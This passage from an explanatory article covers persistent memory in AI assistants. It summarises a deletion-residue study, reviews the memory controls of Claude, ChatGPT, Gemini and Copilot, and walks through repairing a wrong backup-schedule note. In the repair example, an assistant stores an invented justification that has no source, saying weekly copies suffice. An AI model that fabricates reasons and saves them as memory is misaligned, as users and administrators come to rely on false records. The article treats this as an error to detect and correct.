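In June 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how much survives in such copies. They hid invented secret codes in long conversations, had the system store them, deleted them in different ways and then tried to get the agent to reveal them. Their Forgetting Residue Score is the share of codes that the agent still reveals word for word. They calculate it separately for the original messages and the summaries, and report the worse of the two:

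$$\text{FRS}_{\text{worst}} = \max(\text{FRS}_{\text{raw}},\ \text{FRS}_{\text{summary}})$$

The table compares a memory of original messages with a memory of key facts that a model extracted from them.

| What the system did | Gemma 3 12B, messages | Gemma 3 12B, key facts | GPT-4o mini, messages | GPT-4o mini, key facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Removed the code from the original messages only | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
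| Also rewrote the affected summaries | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Removed the code from every layer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Replaced it with "[REDACTED]" in every layer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The score was 0.21 both when the system deleted the original and when it deleted nothing, so it does not mean that deletion works about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the codes had already disappeared when the model extracted the key facts, and deleting the original made no difference to those that survived. Any method that also changed the summaries brought the score to zero.

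These deletion tests covered only 50 conversations and searched only for exact strings, so they would miss "we could lose a week's work" as a trace of the weekly schedule. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether embeddings or caches still held traces, so the zeros apply only to what the agent revealed in text. A secret code is also easier to delete than a false belief, because the agent is unlikely to draw further conclusions from it.

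### Controls in current assistants

Users of consumer assistants can inspect some of this themselves. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026), Claude has written to memory during a chat since 25 August 2026, instead of summarising the conversation afterwards. Users can read, edit or delete everything it remembers in a list of short files. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* promises that if a user corrects a company's old name in one file, every later conversation will get it right. That should work for a name that appears in one file, but the announcement doesn't mention conclusions Claude may have stored in other files.

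Users can view and correct a summary of ChatGPT's memory, but OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often without deleting the source. Some ChatGPT plans offer a version history for saved memories, which would help users tell when a memory changed. Gemini users can find, edit and delete their saved information, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

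Deleting a chat is an unreliable way to remove what an assistant learned from it. Saved memories survive in ChatGPT, and Microsoft gives the same warning for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Claude used to remove the contents of deleted conversations from its memory summary. In the new version, related memories stay until the user deletes them separately, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Turning memory off doesn't necessarily clean it either. Copilot stops using its saved memories but keeps them, and Claude does the same when a user pauses memory. (Resetting Claude's memory deletes everything permanently.)

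The products also indicate which memories they used, but users can't fully rely on this. ChatGPT may list sources below an answer, though the list can be incomplete. Gemini usually shows a label when it has used saved information, but Google says the label is sometimes wrong. In company accounts, Anthropic doesn't log the edits that individual members make to their memories, so an administrator would have trouble finding out when "nightly" became "weekly".

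A user can make a rough removal test by asking the same question with and without memory. Gemini has a "Try without personalization" option for this, and ChatGPT has temporary chats that users can set to "Unpersonalized" before they begin. In Claude, the user can pause memory and open a new chat, since an old conversation can also contain the claim. Google notes that Gemini can still use earlier parts of a chat after the user turns personalization off. If the answers differ, something in memory matters, but the test doesn't identify which entry.

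### Repairing the backup note

Suppose an employee tells the administrator on Thursday that the schedule looks odd. Before changing anything, the administrator saves the whole memory store, including its earlier versions, and stops the assistant from writing new memories. The saved copy should stay outside the assistant's search, since retrieving old values can mislead it. The version history shows that "nightly" became "weekly" on Monday night.

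The administrator then opens the server's log, which shows a copy at two every morning. Restoring "nightly" only because it is the older value would be a mistake if the company had changed its schedule on Monday, so the administrator needs to check the log first.

The administrator next looks for what the assistant built on the false note. A search for "weekly" could miss some of it, so the administrator reads every entry the system has written since Monday night. Four of them depend on the schedule: the seven-day figure, the advice that clients keep copies of the week's orders, the line about the insurer, and the assistant's invented claim that weekly copies are enough because the files change slowly. With thousands of entries, removal tests could help narrow them down.

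The order of corrections matters. Chae and colleagues' method withdraws every conclusion with a recorded link to the corrected fact, then recomputes them, starting with those closest to that fact. Each recomputation uses all the inputs the conclusion needs, including any missing from the record of links. In simulated episodes with five levels of reasoning, agents using GPT-5.6 Luna gave an average of 0.94 wrong final answers per episode without repair and 0.10 with it. A complete record of links would have lowered the average to 0.04.

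Here, the repair starts with the schedule and then moves to the possible loss, which becomes at most one day's work. The assistant should reconsider the advice to clients only after both are corrected, because before then it would still be reading the seven-day figure. The advice and the line about the insurer both still hold. The administrator deletes the invented reason because it has no source, then has the system rewrite its summaries, recompute the embeddings and clear the cache.

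Finally, the administrator retests the assistant in a fresh session that can't write to memory. She asks for the backup schedule, then asks a question that wrongly presents backups as weekly, then requests a recovery plan without mentioning the schedule. Repeating these questions after the next consolidation can catch an error that rewriting has brought back.

| Step | Main cost | Weak point | Experimental support |
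|---|---|---|---|
| Save the old store | Storage, and a pause in new memories | Keeps private data that a user may want deleted | No direct test |
| Check an independent source | Minutes for a log, much longer for a disputed claim | The source may copy the agent's own answers | Yes: Kwon's agents with a correct staff directory |
| Trace derived notes | Reading many entries, or recording links from the start | Misses older notes that the system rewrote without a new date | Partial: Chae and colleagues, with recorded links |
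| Correct or recompute them | At least one model call for each affected note | The model can make a new mistake | Yes, in simulations: Chae and colleagues |
| Clear the other copies | Rewriting summaries and rebuilding the search index | Paraphrases, and copies in other systems | Partial: Chen and colleagues, for exact text |
| Retest in a fresh session | Several runs of each question | Covers only the questions somebody thought to ask | Indirect: the STALE benchmark |

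These experiments tested the steps separately and mostly on artificial stores, so they don't show how well the whole sequence works. For a small store, it may take less work to wipe the memory and rebuild it from documents that people have checked. Wiping also discards every good note, and the agent may relearn the same error if it can still access the source.

Correcting the notes doesn't undo what the assistant did while they were wrong. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes a repair for both the notes and the actions. It removes the faulty memories, reruns the steps that depended on them and keeps the rest, whereas simpler methods reset the whole memory or delete everything the agent retrieved. Rerunning steps works for a draft or a settings file, but it doesn't help an employee who lost a document on Tuesday and spent the day rewriting it because the assistant had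 said the last copy might be six days old.
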